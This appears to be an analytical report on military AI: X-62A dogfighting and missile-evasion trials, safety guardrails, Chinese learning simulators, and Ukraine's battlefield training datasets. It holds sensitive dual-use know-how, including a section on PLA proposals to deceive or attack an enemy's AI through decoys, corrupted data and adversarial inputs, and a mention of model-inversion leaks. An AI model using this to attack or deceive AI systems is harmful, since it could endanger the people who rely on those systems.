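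The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in that campaign, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own program for longer-range air combat. An official from the laboratory's program said his team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Another official said the data also improved the aircraft models used in simulation. The Air Force made both claims about its own work without providing measurements.

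In September 2023 an agent flying the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The official account is Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters that brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. Safety pilots could disconnect the agents but did not have to during the dogfights.

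The program changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This shows how quickly the engineers worked, but it does not measure how much the agents learned from flying. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the changes also covered test points, control laws and network settings. APL also built the software that linked every agent to the jet and supplied simulated weapons, so a "kill" over the California desert was calculated, much like a laser hit at the National Training Center.

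Officials have not published the agents' win/loss ratio, citing "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Without the ratio, outsiders can't calculate the gap between simulated and real performance, even for the one task on which the agents had a simulated record. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests accomplished. He has a point, since a major aim was to show that a learned policy could fly safely near another aircraft.

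In *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer at the developer Shield AI describes agents that fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league of increasingly capable opponents. Before flying, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage and to die in fewer than 10% of those it started at a disadvantage. In-flight limits included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet.

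Shield AI acknowledges that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". Test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance, which engineers added to the training. The correction came from pilots' judgement, a form of operational data that no instrument recorded. The company claims immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no before-and-after scores.

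ACE included RL, varied opponents and corrections from flight tests, which are nearly all the elements of a hardened model. No public measurement shows how much any of them helped.

### Keeping safety limits outside the learned policy

The rapid updates were possible partly because the X-62A has a safety trip system, which takes control away from an agent that exceeds set limits. As long as the trip system works, engineers can change the policy without proving that every new version is safe. Breaking Defense reports that there was still no way to certify an aircraft under machine-learned control, so a separate safety system is a practical answer for now.

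An abrupt trip ends the manoeuvre, however, which would be a poor outcome in combat. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler alternative on the X-62A. Their system, Guardrails, uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft can still stay within its limits and falls to zero at the edge. It works in four steps:

1. Read the aircraft's current state.
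2. Predict what would happen if the aircraft now began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn.
3. Find the smallest margin to any limit during that turn.
4. Mix the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

In symbols, the smallest margin for a state x is

$$h_I(x)=\min\left\{h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T}h(\varphi_b(\tau,x))\right\}$$

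Here φ_b(τ, x) is the predicted state after τ seconds of the backup manoeuvre and T is how far ahead the system looks. The function h measures the margin to the limits, and h_b checks that the aircraft has completed the turn. The command sent to the aircraft is then

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

where β sets how close to the limit the system begins to intervene noticeably.

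In this example with invented figures, a pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second, while the backup would roll away at 20. The margin is the distance the backup turn would leave between the jet and the boundary, and β is 1/500 per foot.

| Margin left by the backup turn | Weight of the backup, λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 0.02 | 39° per second towards the boundary |
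| 500 ft | 0.37 | 18° per second towards it |
| 200 ft | 0.67 | About 0 |
| 0 ft | 1.00 | 20° per second away from it |

The pilot hardly notices the system far from the boundary, loses influence gradually and cannot cross it, provided that the prediction is right.

Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, had the controls and tried to break the limits set by the guardrails. The guardrails kept the jet between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and held it parallel to a virtual boundary while the pilot tried to roll across it. They also handled several limits at once.

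The researchers describe all 14 as successes, although in tests with a 4 g limit on the force of a turn, the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its command within the limit, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in its simplified model. That model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and sets the angle of attack to zero. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the model rather than the jet, and the researchers suggest adding a margin to cover the difference or modelling the controls better. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

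The pilot was a good adversary who deliberately challenged the limits, but followed a test plan rather than searching systematically for the worst sequence of commands. The tests also do not show how a learned agent would behave under this supervision. Near a boundary, the jet would stop following the agent's commands, which an agent trained without Guardrails would never have experienced in simulation. The obvious remedy is to include Guardrails in the training simulator.

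Like the fixed limit that protected the wind turbines from false readings, these limits keep the worst outcome from depending on what the network has learned. They don't make the agent fight better, and an enemy could still defeat it while it stays well within them.

### Have Remy: escaping a simulated missile

Have Remy (2025) tested robustness more directly, because it examined whether agents trained in deliberately simple, randomised simulations could fly a real jet. The agents had to evade a surface-to-air missile. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked on the project with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Lockheed Martin disclosed it in February 2026.

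Aerospace America interviewed two Air Force officers and a Lockheed Martin manager who took part. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and the best moved through low-, medium- and high-fidelity simulators. Students sat in the cockpit of the high-fidelity simulator and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. In flight, a crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed over control. The trial ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit or the jet exceeded its safety limits.

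Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) makes larger claims, which are best kept apart from the participants' account.

| | Participants' account | Lockheed Martin's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dozens of agents in simplified, randomised scenarios | Billions of simulated missions; training shaped in hours |
| Flights | About six, with at least five agents | Over 100 test points |
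| Transfer to the jet | The method worked | "Robust sim-to-real transfer" |
| Correction | Not described | Flight behaviour recreated in simulation; updates within hours |
| Share of missiles evaded | Not given | Not given |

The participants said that evasion was impossible in some scenarios and that the aim was to test the method, which reasonably explains the missing success rate. Even so, they could have compared the agents' success in simulation and in flight on the same scenarios. Without that comparison, the term "robust" has no quantitative support. The 100 test points also covered at least five agents, so each agent flew at most 20 on average, and perhaps fewer in any one version if the engineers updated the agents during testing.

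The missile was simulated during the test flights as well as in training. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* states that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the jet received a simulated warning. The flights therefore tested whether the agents could handle the real aircraft, but they could not reveal errors in the missile model. An agent that escaped the simulated missile by exploiting such an error would pass the test but fail against a real missile in war.

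To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down relative to the cockpit, which lifted the crew out of their seats. One officer said the agents sometimes did things a fighter pilot would not recognise as a traditional evasion technique. Such a manoeuvre might be a good idea that pilots dislike because it is unpleasant, or it might work only against the simulated missile. More flights against the same simulated missile wouldn't show which.

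### How much to randomise

Neither account identifies what Have Remy randomised. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), about a small drone, gives an idea of what developers usually vary. It adds noise that matches the accuracy of the sensors and varies the aircraft's measured physical values. Both the noise and the variation increase as training gets harder, so that the network learns basic control before it faces large errors.

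The width of the variation matters. In a hypothetical example, a jet must roll through 180 degrees before a certain moment to escape a missile, but starting the roll too early gives away some advantage. The jet rolls at 100 degrees per second in the simulator but only 80 in reality, and the agent cannot measure the true rate in advance.

| Training | Slowest roll in training | Time the agent allows | Result on the real jet, which needs 2.25 s |
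|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 100° per second | 1.8 s | 0.45 s too late |
| Varied by 30% either way | 70° per second | 2.6 s | 0.3 s earlier than necessary |
| Corrected to 80, then varied by 5% | 76° per second | 2.4 s | 0.1 s earlier than necessary |

This assumes that a late roll has such serious consequences that the agent always allows for the slowest case. Wide variation saves the aircraft but reduces performance somewhat, and using a few flight records avoids most of that loss.

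Real drones show the same pattern. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested racing policies on quadcopters, flying each policy through gates three times as the battery ran down. Performance improved as the variation fell from 30% to 10%, but with no variation the drone missed the gates. The gap between simulated and real rewards widened as the variation shrank, even between 30% and 10%, where real performance improved. Choosing a policy only for its smaller gap would therefore have meant choosing the slower one.

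Those flights lasted 12 seconds each and covered a single race track, so 10% is not a recommended value for a fighter. The right width depends on how well the engineers know the aircraft and how serious each kind of error would be.

### Correcting the simulator from flight records

Lockheed Martin claims that its engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in the air, then find and fix the problem and send an updated agent to the X-62A within hours. The company does not describe its procedure or give an example of a fault. A typical procedure would be:

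1. Record the aircraft's state and the agent's commands throughout the flight.
2. Start the simulator from the same state and replay the recorded commands. If the simulated path departs from the real one, the error is in the simulator, because the commands are identical.
3. Adjust the simulator's settings until the paths agree.
4. Let the agent fly the corrected simulation itself, and check whether the unwanted behaviour appears.
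5. Change or retrain the agent, and test it in conditions that played no part in the correction.

The replay in step 2 shows whether the simulator represents the aircraft well. Letting the agent fly freely in step 4 also shows whether the simulator reproduces the agent's reactions, where small errors accumulate. If the behaviour appears even in the original simulator, the fault was in the policy, and correcting the aircraft model won't help.

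The last step is easy to neglect when an aircraft is waiting to fly. The corrected agent may behave well only in the recorded situation, just as KataGo learned to counter only particular versions of the cyclic attack. A correction based on one day's flights may also be specific to that day's fuel load and weather. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether Have Remy repeated the cycle of training and flying or went through it once. A repeated cycle would be stronger evidence for the method, especially if Lockheed Martin published how each update performed in new scenarios.

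Retraining within hours would still be valuable against an enemy who adapts, but Lockheed Martin's engineers had recordings of a jet they could fully instrument. Nobody will have such recordings of an enemy's missile, so correcting the missile model would take longer and be less certain.

### The August 2026 trial with a real sensor

Until recently, the X-62A's agents did not rely on real sensors to find their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists this among the limits of the aircraft's tests, along with the lack of uncooperative adversaries and missions beyond air-to-air combat.

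Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, a press release dated August 4, 2026, announced progress in using sensor data to guide AI intercepts. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, whose infrared search-and-track sensor followed a live T-38 jet and sent its data to an agent. The agent then flew the X-62A into a position to intercept. Over eight flights, the jet carried out 27 intercepts under AI control. The engineers had taken three months to integrate the agents with the aircraft and test them on the ground.

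This is an advance over AlphaDogfight, where the agent received its opponent's exact position. Here the agent had to act on what an infrared sensor and its software could provide. Such a sensor can lose a target behind cloud, and because it detects heat without sending out a signal, it usually measures direction better than distance.

The number 27 is harder to interpret, because Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted or what counted as a success. Suppose that it attempted 27, succeeded every time and that the results were independent. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 27 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁷. The highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

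$$f = 1-0.05^{1/27}\approx 10.5\%$$

The same calculation for other numbers shows how slowly confidence grows.

| Successes in a row | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the agent had needed 30 attempts for its 27 successes, the limit would be about 24%. The results also may not be independent, because intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor's condition and probably the target's pilot. In the extreme case, all intercepts on a flight succeed or fail together, so the eight flights provide only eight independent results and the limit rises to about 31%.

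All of these figures also depend on future intercepts resembling the test. Lockheed Martin does not report whether the T-38 tried to escape or to deceive the sensor with flares. A head of Skunk Works said that the agent could close the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The trial makes it plausible that the agent is effective against a target of this kind, but showing that it is reliable would require many more intercepts, a published count of failures and a target whose pilot was trying to make the agent fail.

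### AI Reinforcements and harder opponents

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program plans to study several agents that fight together with incomplete information, uncertainty and concept drift. Concept drift means that the relationship a model learned stops holding, for example because an enemy changes tactics or a new missile reacts differently to the same turn. Domain randomisation prepares an agent for such a change only if the developer anticipated it.

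The test pilot also points out that ACE gave its teams a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks, and a fixed training method. This made the agents easier to compare and to fly safely, but it may slow the work as sensors and missions change.

Aerospace America described AIR as ongoing in 2026, and the two officers from Have Remy expect the program to use their methods for training and evaluating agents. The X-62A is due to receive a radar, which The Aviationist expects will allow tests of how agents identify threats. With a radar and an infrared sensor on board, testers could give an agent conflicting readings in flight. They could also measure its performance before and after an opponent changes tactics, and again after retraining, to see how robust it was and how quickly it recovered.

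## Chinese simulators that learn from pilots and commanders

Engineers used flight records and pilots' advice to correct the X-62A's agents between flights. Chinese state media describe a flight simulator whose AI opponent learns directly from every pilot who fights it. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published the story in June 2021, and the state-run *Global Times* then summarised it in English.

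### An opponent that reuses the tactics that beat it

*PLA Daily* interviewed Fang Guoyu, a group leader in an air force brigade and a top performer in a recent real-world air-combat exercise. Fang said that he beat the AI easily at first, but that it learned from each session's data and improved. Business Insider's *China says its fighter pilots are battling AI aircraft in simulated dogfights* quotes him as saying, "The move with which you defeated it today will be in its hands tomorrow." He later won a close fight with carefully planned tactics, and the AI used the same tactics to beat him in the next session.

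There is little information about results. According to Janes, a defence publisher, Fang could not beat the machine in the end. *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which says it is possible that the AI defeated several pilots in a handful of virtual exercises. But every detail comes from state-controlled outlets, as The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* points out. None of these accounts names the algorithm, explains how or when the developers update it, or gives a win rate.

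The learning loop would have to work roughly like this:

1. The simulator records both aircraft's movements, their controls and the result.
2. Software or an engineer picks out what the pilot did to win.
3. The developers update the AI with those records.
4. The pilots fight the new version and look for another way to beat it.

Step 3 could work in several ways, with different weaknesses.

| Possible method | What it needs | When it would probably fail |
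|---|---|---|
| Store the manoeuvre and replay it | One recorded fight | The next fight starts at a different speed or height |
| Imitation learning from pilots' records | Many fights | The fight reaches a position that no pilot recorded |
| RL against a simulated copy of the pilot | A few fights and a lot of computing | The real pilot reacts differently from the copy |

Fang's story is consistent with any of these methods, and the AI may already have known the manoeuvre. A useful test would be to start the fight from ten unfamiliar positions. If the AI could still use the tactic, that would show it had learned to do more than repeat recorded moves.

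The best argument for the Chinese approach is that step 4 makes the loop a form of adversarial training with people as the adversaries. Pilots can try ideas that an AI would never meet in self-play, which might expose blind spots like those that adversarial policies exploited in KataGo.

### Learning the habits of one brigade

The main risk is that the AI learns only how a few of the brigade's own pilots fly. Suppose the brigade's pilots break left 80% of the time when attacked from behind, while an enemy's pilots do so only 20% of the time. The invented figures below are the AI's chances of winning.

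| AI's tactic | Pilot breaks left | Pilot breaks right | Against the brigade | Against the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a left turn | 90% | 20% | 76% | 34% |
| Stay ready for either | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Training against the brigade favours the first tactic, which then does badly against the enemy. More sessions with the same pilots would only strengthen the AI's prediction that pilots break left.

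A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little those extra sessions add. If each pilot flies m fights and there are n fights in total, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent fights, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between pilots. With ρ = 0.3, 200 fights by ten pilots are worth about 30 independent ones. Another 800 fights by the same ten pilots raise this only to about 33, while 200 fights spread over 40 pilots are worth about 91. The developers should therefore recruit more pilots before they schedule more sessions.

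Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at the US Navy's TOPGUN school, told Business Insider that an unrealistic simulator would just train pilots to fight AI. The same problem would also affect the AI, because it would learn from pilots who had adapted to its quirks.

It also conflicts with another aim of Chinese training. According to *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, the PLA creates "blue forces" to imitate potential adversaries, especially the United States and its allies. An AI that copies Fang's best moves may become harder to beat, but it will also fly more like a Chinese pilot. The developers could reduce this problem by keeping some opponents fixed and basing them on what they know of foreign tactics.

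Newer training systems might supply more varied data. Halldale's 2026 report *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* says that pilots on the ground can now control virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters that join real aircraft in exercises. These exercises could provide data from pilots in several units and from real flights, although the report doesn't mention an AI that learns from it.

### The virtual commander

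A second Chinese project models a commander instead of a pilot. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The researchers disclosed it in May 2024, and it holds supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Chen writes that it mirrors a human commander's experience, thought patterns, personality and even flaws, and learns quickly from the virtual wars.

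*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) probably describes the same system, since the name, college and lead researcher match. Its abstract is much more modest. It presents a framework based on natural decision-making theory, which concerns how experienced people recognise a familiar kind of situation and act without comparing every option. Experts could write much of such a model by hand, without exercise records. The abstract names no learning algorithm and reports no test results, so although there is good evidence of a design, there is little evidence that the virtual commander learns.

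Joint simulations need someone to make the commanders' decisions, but EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that too few human commanders are available. A virtual one would let planners run the same campaign many times without people. Giving it human flaws could be useful, because a plan that works only under a perfect commander is fragile. But a thousand runs with one virtual commander would all reflect the same habits, so planners would learn more if they varied its experience and personality between runs, much as domain randomisation varies friction or wind.

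The virtual commander that Chen describes is confined to the laboratory because a political rule allows only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission to mobilise the PLA, so an AI cannot lead real forces. The rule keeps authority with people, but it also means the virtual commander can learn only from simulated wars. Exercises could still help indirectly. ISW describes a cycle in which the PLA tests lessons from war games in exercises and uses the results to design new games. No public account shows that the virtual commander has been through this cycle.

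### Progress or signalling?

One reason to think the progress is real is that neither claim requires unknown technology. American companies had already shown in AlphaDogfight that learned agents could beat a pilot in simulation, and ISW traces the PLA's contests for war-gaming AI back to 2017. Chinese researchers have since claimed a result outside the simulator. Chen's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a small AI-flown drone that outmanoeuvred a drone flown remotely by a human. The account covers one fight, and remote control may have put the human at a disadvantage.

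The researchers published that result a month after the US military announced that AI had flown an F-16. The timing may be a coincidence, or China may have wanted to show that it was keeping up.

The simulator story calls for caution, even though it seems more believable because it embarrasses a leading pilot. *The Humble Brag*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, examines a Chinese simulation, reported in the press in January 2025, in which American missiles sank a Chinese warship. The apparent admission of weakness also advertised the ship's electronic defences and the researchers' knowledge of the missile. It might have been a sales pitch to other parts of the military, or a way to show that the PLA confronts its weaknesses. *PLA Daily* could have published Fang's defeat for similar reasons, since his loss makes a Chinese system look good.

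Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that the simulator works as described. Suppose also that editors would publish the story 50% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if the simulator is much cruder. Seeing the story published should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 56%. A win rate against pilots who had never flown against the AI would be far more informative. Most likely, the simulator exists and improves in some way, and the newspaper chose the most impressive story.

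### What Chinese experts see as their obstacles

Chinese specialists are much less confident when they write for each other. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss barriers to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

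| Problem | What some of the articles report | Remedies they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Some data are still on paper, and units have trouble sharing them | Common data standards; commercial partners |
| Realism | Exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat | Simulated data; methods that learn from few examples |
| Labels | Confusion and deception make battle data hard to label | Methods that need fewer labels; human knowledge in a form machines can use |
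| Testing | Standards are lacking, tests are expensive, and nobody can test every scenario | Standard test datasets; dedicated facilities; tests of parts before whole systems |
| Deception | Altered inputs fool neural networks, and decoys and camouflage fool sensors | More and better sensors |

Realism is an especially serious concern for the PLA, which last fought a war in 1979. Some of the writers doubt that data can ever give an AI weapon combat experience. A brigade's simulator may still work well, because it records every movement automatically. But it cannot add the realism that the exercises lack, and exercise data would still be biased even if every unit kept perfect digital records.

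These articles are better evidence than the state media stories in one respect, because they were written for Chinese specialists who might notice an exaggeration. But censorship can remove criticism, many of the writers have no access to secret projects, and researchers who want funding have a reason to emphasise unsolved problems. Bresnick selected the 59 articles from 130 on military AI because they discussed barriers, so they can't show how common such doubts are. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can harm a career. That is reasonable, but a call for better testing doesn't prove that present testing is poor.

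Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some problems with records may be easing. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reports new PLA guidance on how units should collect, label and track data, which are then used in training scenarios and reviews after exercises. The link between simulators and real fighters should also produce more digital records. Neither report shows how many units follow the guidance or whether any model has improved.

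Correcting the simulators still looked difficult at the start of this period. *Digital twin battlefield* (Xiong and Li, 2025) says that current combat simulations are slow to interpret a changing situation and that their physical models cannot be updated. It proposes a simulation that incoming data would keep up to date, but the paper, submitted in January 2024, presents a concept rather than a working system. There is no comparable public sign of improvement in testing.

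### How Chinese military writers propose to defeat an opponent's AI

The experts' worry about deception also gives them ideas for attacking an enemy's AI. Defense One describes a series in *PLA Daily* that divides such an AI into three targets (data, algorithms and computing power) and recommends attacking all three at once. Developers of models that might face the PLA can use these attacks as conditions for training and testing.

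| Target | Chinese proposals, in general terms | What the model should face |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decoys, disguised vehicles and corrupted records | False targets that look right to several sensors; training records with some wrong labels |
| Algorithms | Inputs designed to mislead and unexpected manoeuvres | Attackers that retrain after each defence; opponents with unfamiliar styles |
| Computing power | Floods of signals, and strikes on data centres and links | Late, missing or excessive data, and less computing than planned |

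Adversarial training against faint changes to pixels covers very little of this list. Testing against each kind of attack separately would also be too easy. A model that withstands each kind 90% of the time would withstand all three together about 73% of the time if its failures were independent. The combined result could be worse, because a model short of computing power has less time to check a suspicious target against a second sensor. ARMOR, the drone controller that withstood false readings, also did worse when two sensors failed together.

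The PLA also practises deception in exercises. Defense One recounts a night battle at the Zhurihe training ground between Red and Blue, which plays the enemy. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified what looked like Red's artillery, and Blue's strikes appeared to succeed. But many of the targets were decoys, and firing at them revealed Blue's positions. Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units by the time exercise control stopped the battle. The account relies on the Red commander's explanation and doesn't separate the AI's errors from those of Blue's officers.

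Data from such an exercise could be very useful for training because it is easier to label than combat data. At Zhurihe, the organisers could know which guns were decoys and label every sensor recording correctly. A developer could then train a model on realistic deception, as long as the training data included decoys from more than one team.

*PLA Daily* also recommends that commanders practise overruling an AI that gives bad advice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and officers overrule 80% of its wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones. If overruling always turns wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones, the officers and AI together are right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. If deception reduces the AI's accuracy to 60%, officers who overrule it at the same rates raise the combined accuracy to 86%. Exercises should therefore include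 conditions with and without deception, and instructors should count the good advice that officers reject as well as the bad advice they catch.

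## Target recognition retrained on data from the field

Decoys like those at Zhurihe are most useful before an army has retrained its recognition software on footage of them. Ukraine retrains such software on a large scale, using video from its ongoing war. Its models are trained to detect tanks, artillery, infantry and drones in camera images. The government now lets companies and some allies train their own models on the same video.

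### The retraining cycle

A recognition model stays current through a cycle of six steps:

1. Collect footage from drones and fixed cameras, with a record of the time, place and sensor.
2. Label it. People mark each vehicle in the image and name its type.
3. Retrain the model on the old and new images together.
4. Test the new version on footage held back from training.
5. Deploy it if it does better than the version in service.
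6. Collect its failures in the field, label them and start again.

This is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people have supplied. It is not RL, because the model takes no actions and receives no reward.

The retraining cycle handles natural change well. If the model misses vehicles in snow, a few thousand labelled images of vehicles in snow will probably help. The cycle gives no guarantee about anything missing from the footage, such as a new type of vehicle. It also does not protect against the worst case, because ordinary training does not search for it. If an enemy alters his camouflage after every update, the cycle becomes a slow form of adversarial training, but similar training did not protect KataGo from retrained attackers.

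Step 4 is easy to get wrong with video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a developer who holds back random frames will test the model on near copies of its training images. It is safer to hold back whole flights, and better still the most recent ones, because they show how the model copes with what has changed.

The same repetition makes video datasets smaller than they look. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, describing millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, with 100 frames from each, and half of the variation lay between flights, the formula used earlier for pilots in a simulator would give about 99,000 independent images. That is still a lot of data, but it is about a fiftieth of the number of frames.

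Step 6 can overlook missed vehicles. An operator notices a false alarm and can report it, but a missed vehicle leaves no record unless someone rewatches the video or finds the vehicle some other way. A cycle that relies on operators' reports will therefore correct false alarms faster than misses.

Companies also have to keep the footage. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Turku in Finland, describes ten days of meetings with soldiers, academics and drone companies in the Kyiv region in July 2025. Only a few companies told Vasankari that they concentrated on collecting field data and training on it. Pilots' stations could record video, but he gathered that nobody made coordinated use of it afterwards. He calls this analysis largely speculative because people were reluctant to discuss the subject. He also visited before Ukraine opened the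 two platforms described below to industry, and these seem designed to fix the problem he saw.

### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

The Dataroom of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened in January 2026 to help interceptor drones find and hit enemy drones without a pilot. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute, the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the American company Palantir as partners. The platform runs on Palantir's software and holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, cites a Ukrainian commander's estimate that Russia can build more than 400 Shahed-type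 drones a day, which explains the interest in interceptors that need little human control.

Only Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can use the Dataroom. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 companies were using it by June 2026. The ministry says the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, which is the variety a model needs to withstand natural change. It also says that training on real data makes recognition much more accurate, but gives no before-and-after scores.

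Avengers Labs covers more kinds of target. Most of its data comes from DELTA, which Ukrainian forces use to share video and the positions of both sides. The same developers built both. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that the collection contains 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. To train models on this data, companies must have no Russian owners, managers or businesses, must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory, and must sign a licence agreement with the ministry.

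The ministry describes two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the final approach. In the other, the drone enters an area, finds a target by itself and continues its mission. The second use needs a much lower false alarm rate, because no one has looked at the object before the drone reacts.

On both platforms, companies train and test their models inside a secure environment, and the footage stays there. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British users of Avengers Labs cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay. The delay protects soldiers who are still fighting, but it also makes the training data older.

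A trained model has to leave the perimeter to be used on a drone, and it may then leak some information. Vasankari describes two attacks that exploit this. Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training set, and model inversion tries to reconstruct sensitive data from the model. Ukraine has not explained in its announcements how it checks models for such leaks.

### Access for allies

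Fedorov announced on March 12, 2026 that allies would be able to train drone software on Ukrainian data. Odessa Journal reported that the head of Ukraine's government promised a platform where manufacturers could train models "without access to sensitive databases". Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine announced a partnership in April that would give German partners data from DELTA and other systems.

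Britain followed on August 24, when its leader and Ukraine's signed the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* in Kyiv. An accompanying government release, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, calls Britain the first international partner to gain access to Avengers Labs. It lists pilot projects with three British firms, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither project develops a target-recognition model, but Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quotes a defence source who said three days after the signing that Britain was considering using the data for that purpose too.

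On September 25 the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that must work with poor communications or without satellite navigation. Livingstone writes that this is the first foreign access to Ukraine's training platform, although Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before.

Allies get footage that no exercise could provide, but it shows Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields and towns, filmed mostly by Ukrainian drones. A British model for another region would need test images from that region. The cable project, for example, uses Ukrainian data, but its first site is a British base where the expected intruders are protesters and people gathering intelligence. A good result in Ukraine would be weak evidence that the system can tell a protester from a passing walker.

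### What "70% of enemy targets" means

The Defence Ministry says its detection system, trained on the Avengers dataset, processes more than 100,000 video streams from drones each month and detects 70% of all enemy targets. Other sources, including Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) and the government website Digital State, use the 70% figure to mean different things.

| Source | What the 70% refers to |
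|---|---|
| Digital State | Enemy vehicles and equipment that the software recognises and classifies |
| Euromaidan Press, October 2025 | "Accuracy" in detecting unique pieces of equipment |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, August 2026 | All enemy targets, which the software detects in real time, by day and night |
| Antoniuk, August 2026 | Enemy targets that the software helps identify |

Finding a vehicle is easier than finding it and naming its type, so these are different measurements. The range of targets also seems to have grown. In October 2025 the claim covered equipment, and night detection was still in preparation. By August 2026 it covered all targets at any hour. The software may have improved just enough to keep its score on a harder task, but it is at least as likely that officials reused an old figure.

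Taken literally, the ministry's figure is recall, the share of real targets that the model finds. Precision, the share of its detections that are real, is a separate quantity:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

TP is the number of targets found, FN the number of targets missed and FP the number of false alarms. False alarms don't affect recall, so a model could reach 100% recall by marking every object in every frame. In this invented example, the model always finds 700 of 1,000 real targets.

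| False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 700 | 70% | 50% |
| 6,300 | 70% | 10% |

An officer could rely on the first model but would soon ignore the third. With 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would mean someone would have to check more than 3,300 a day.

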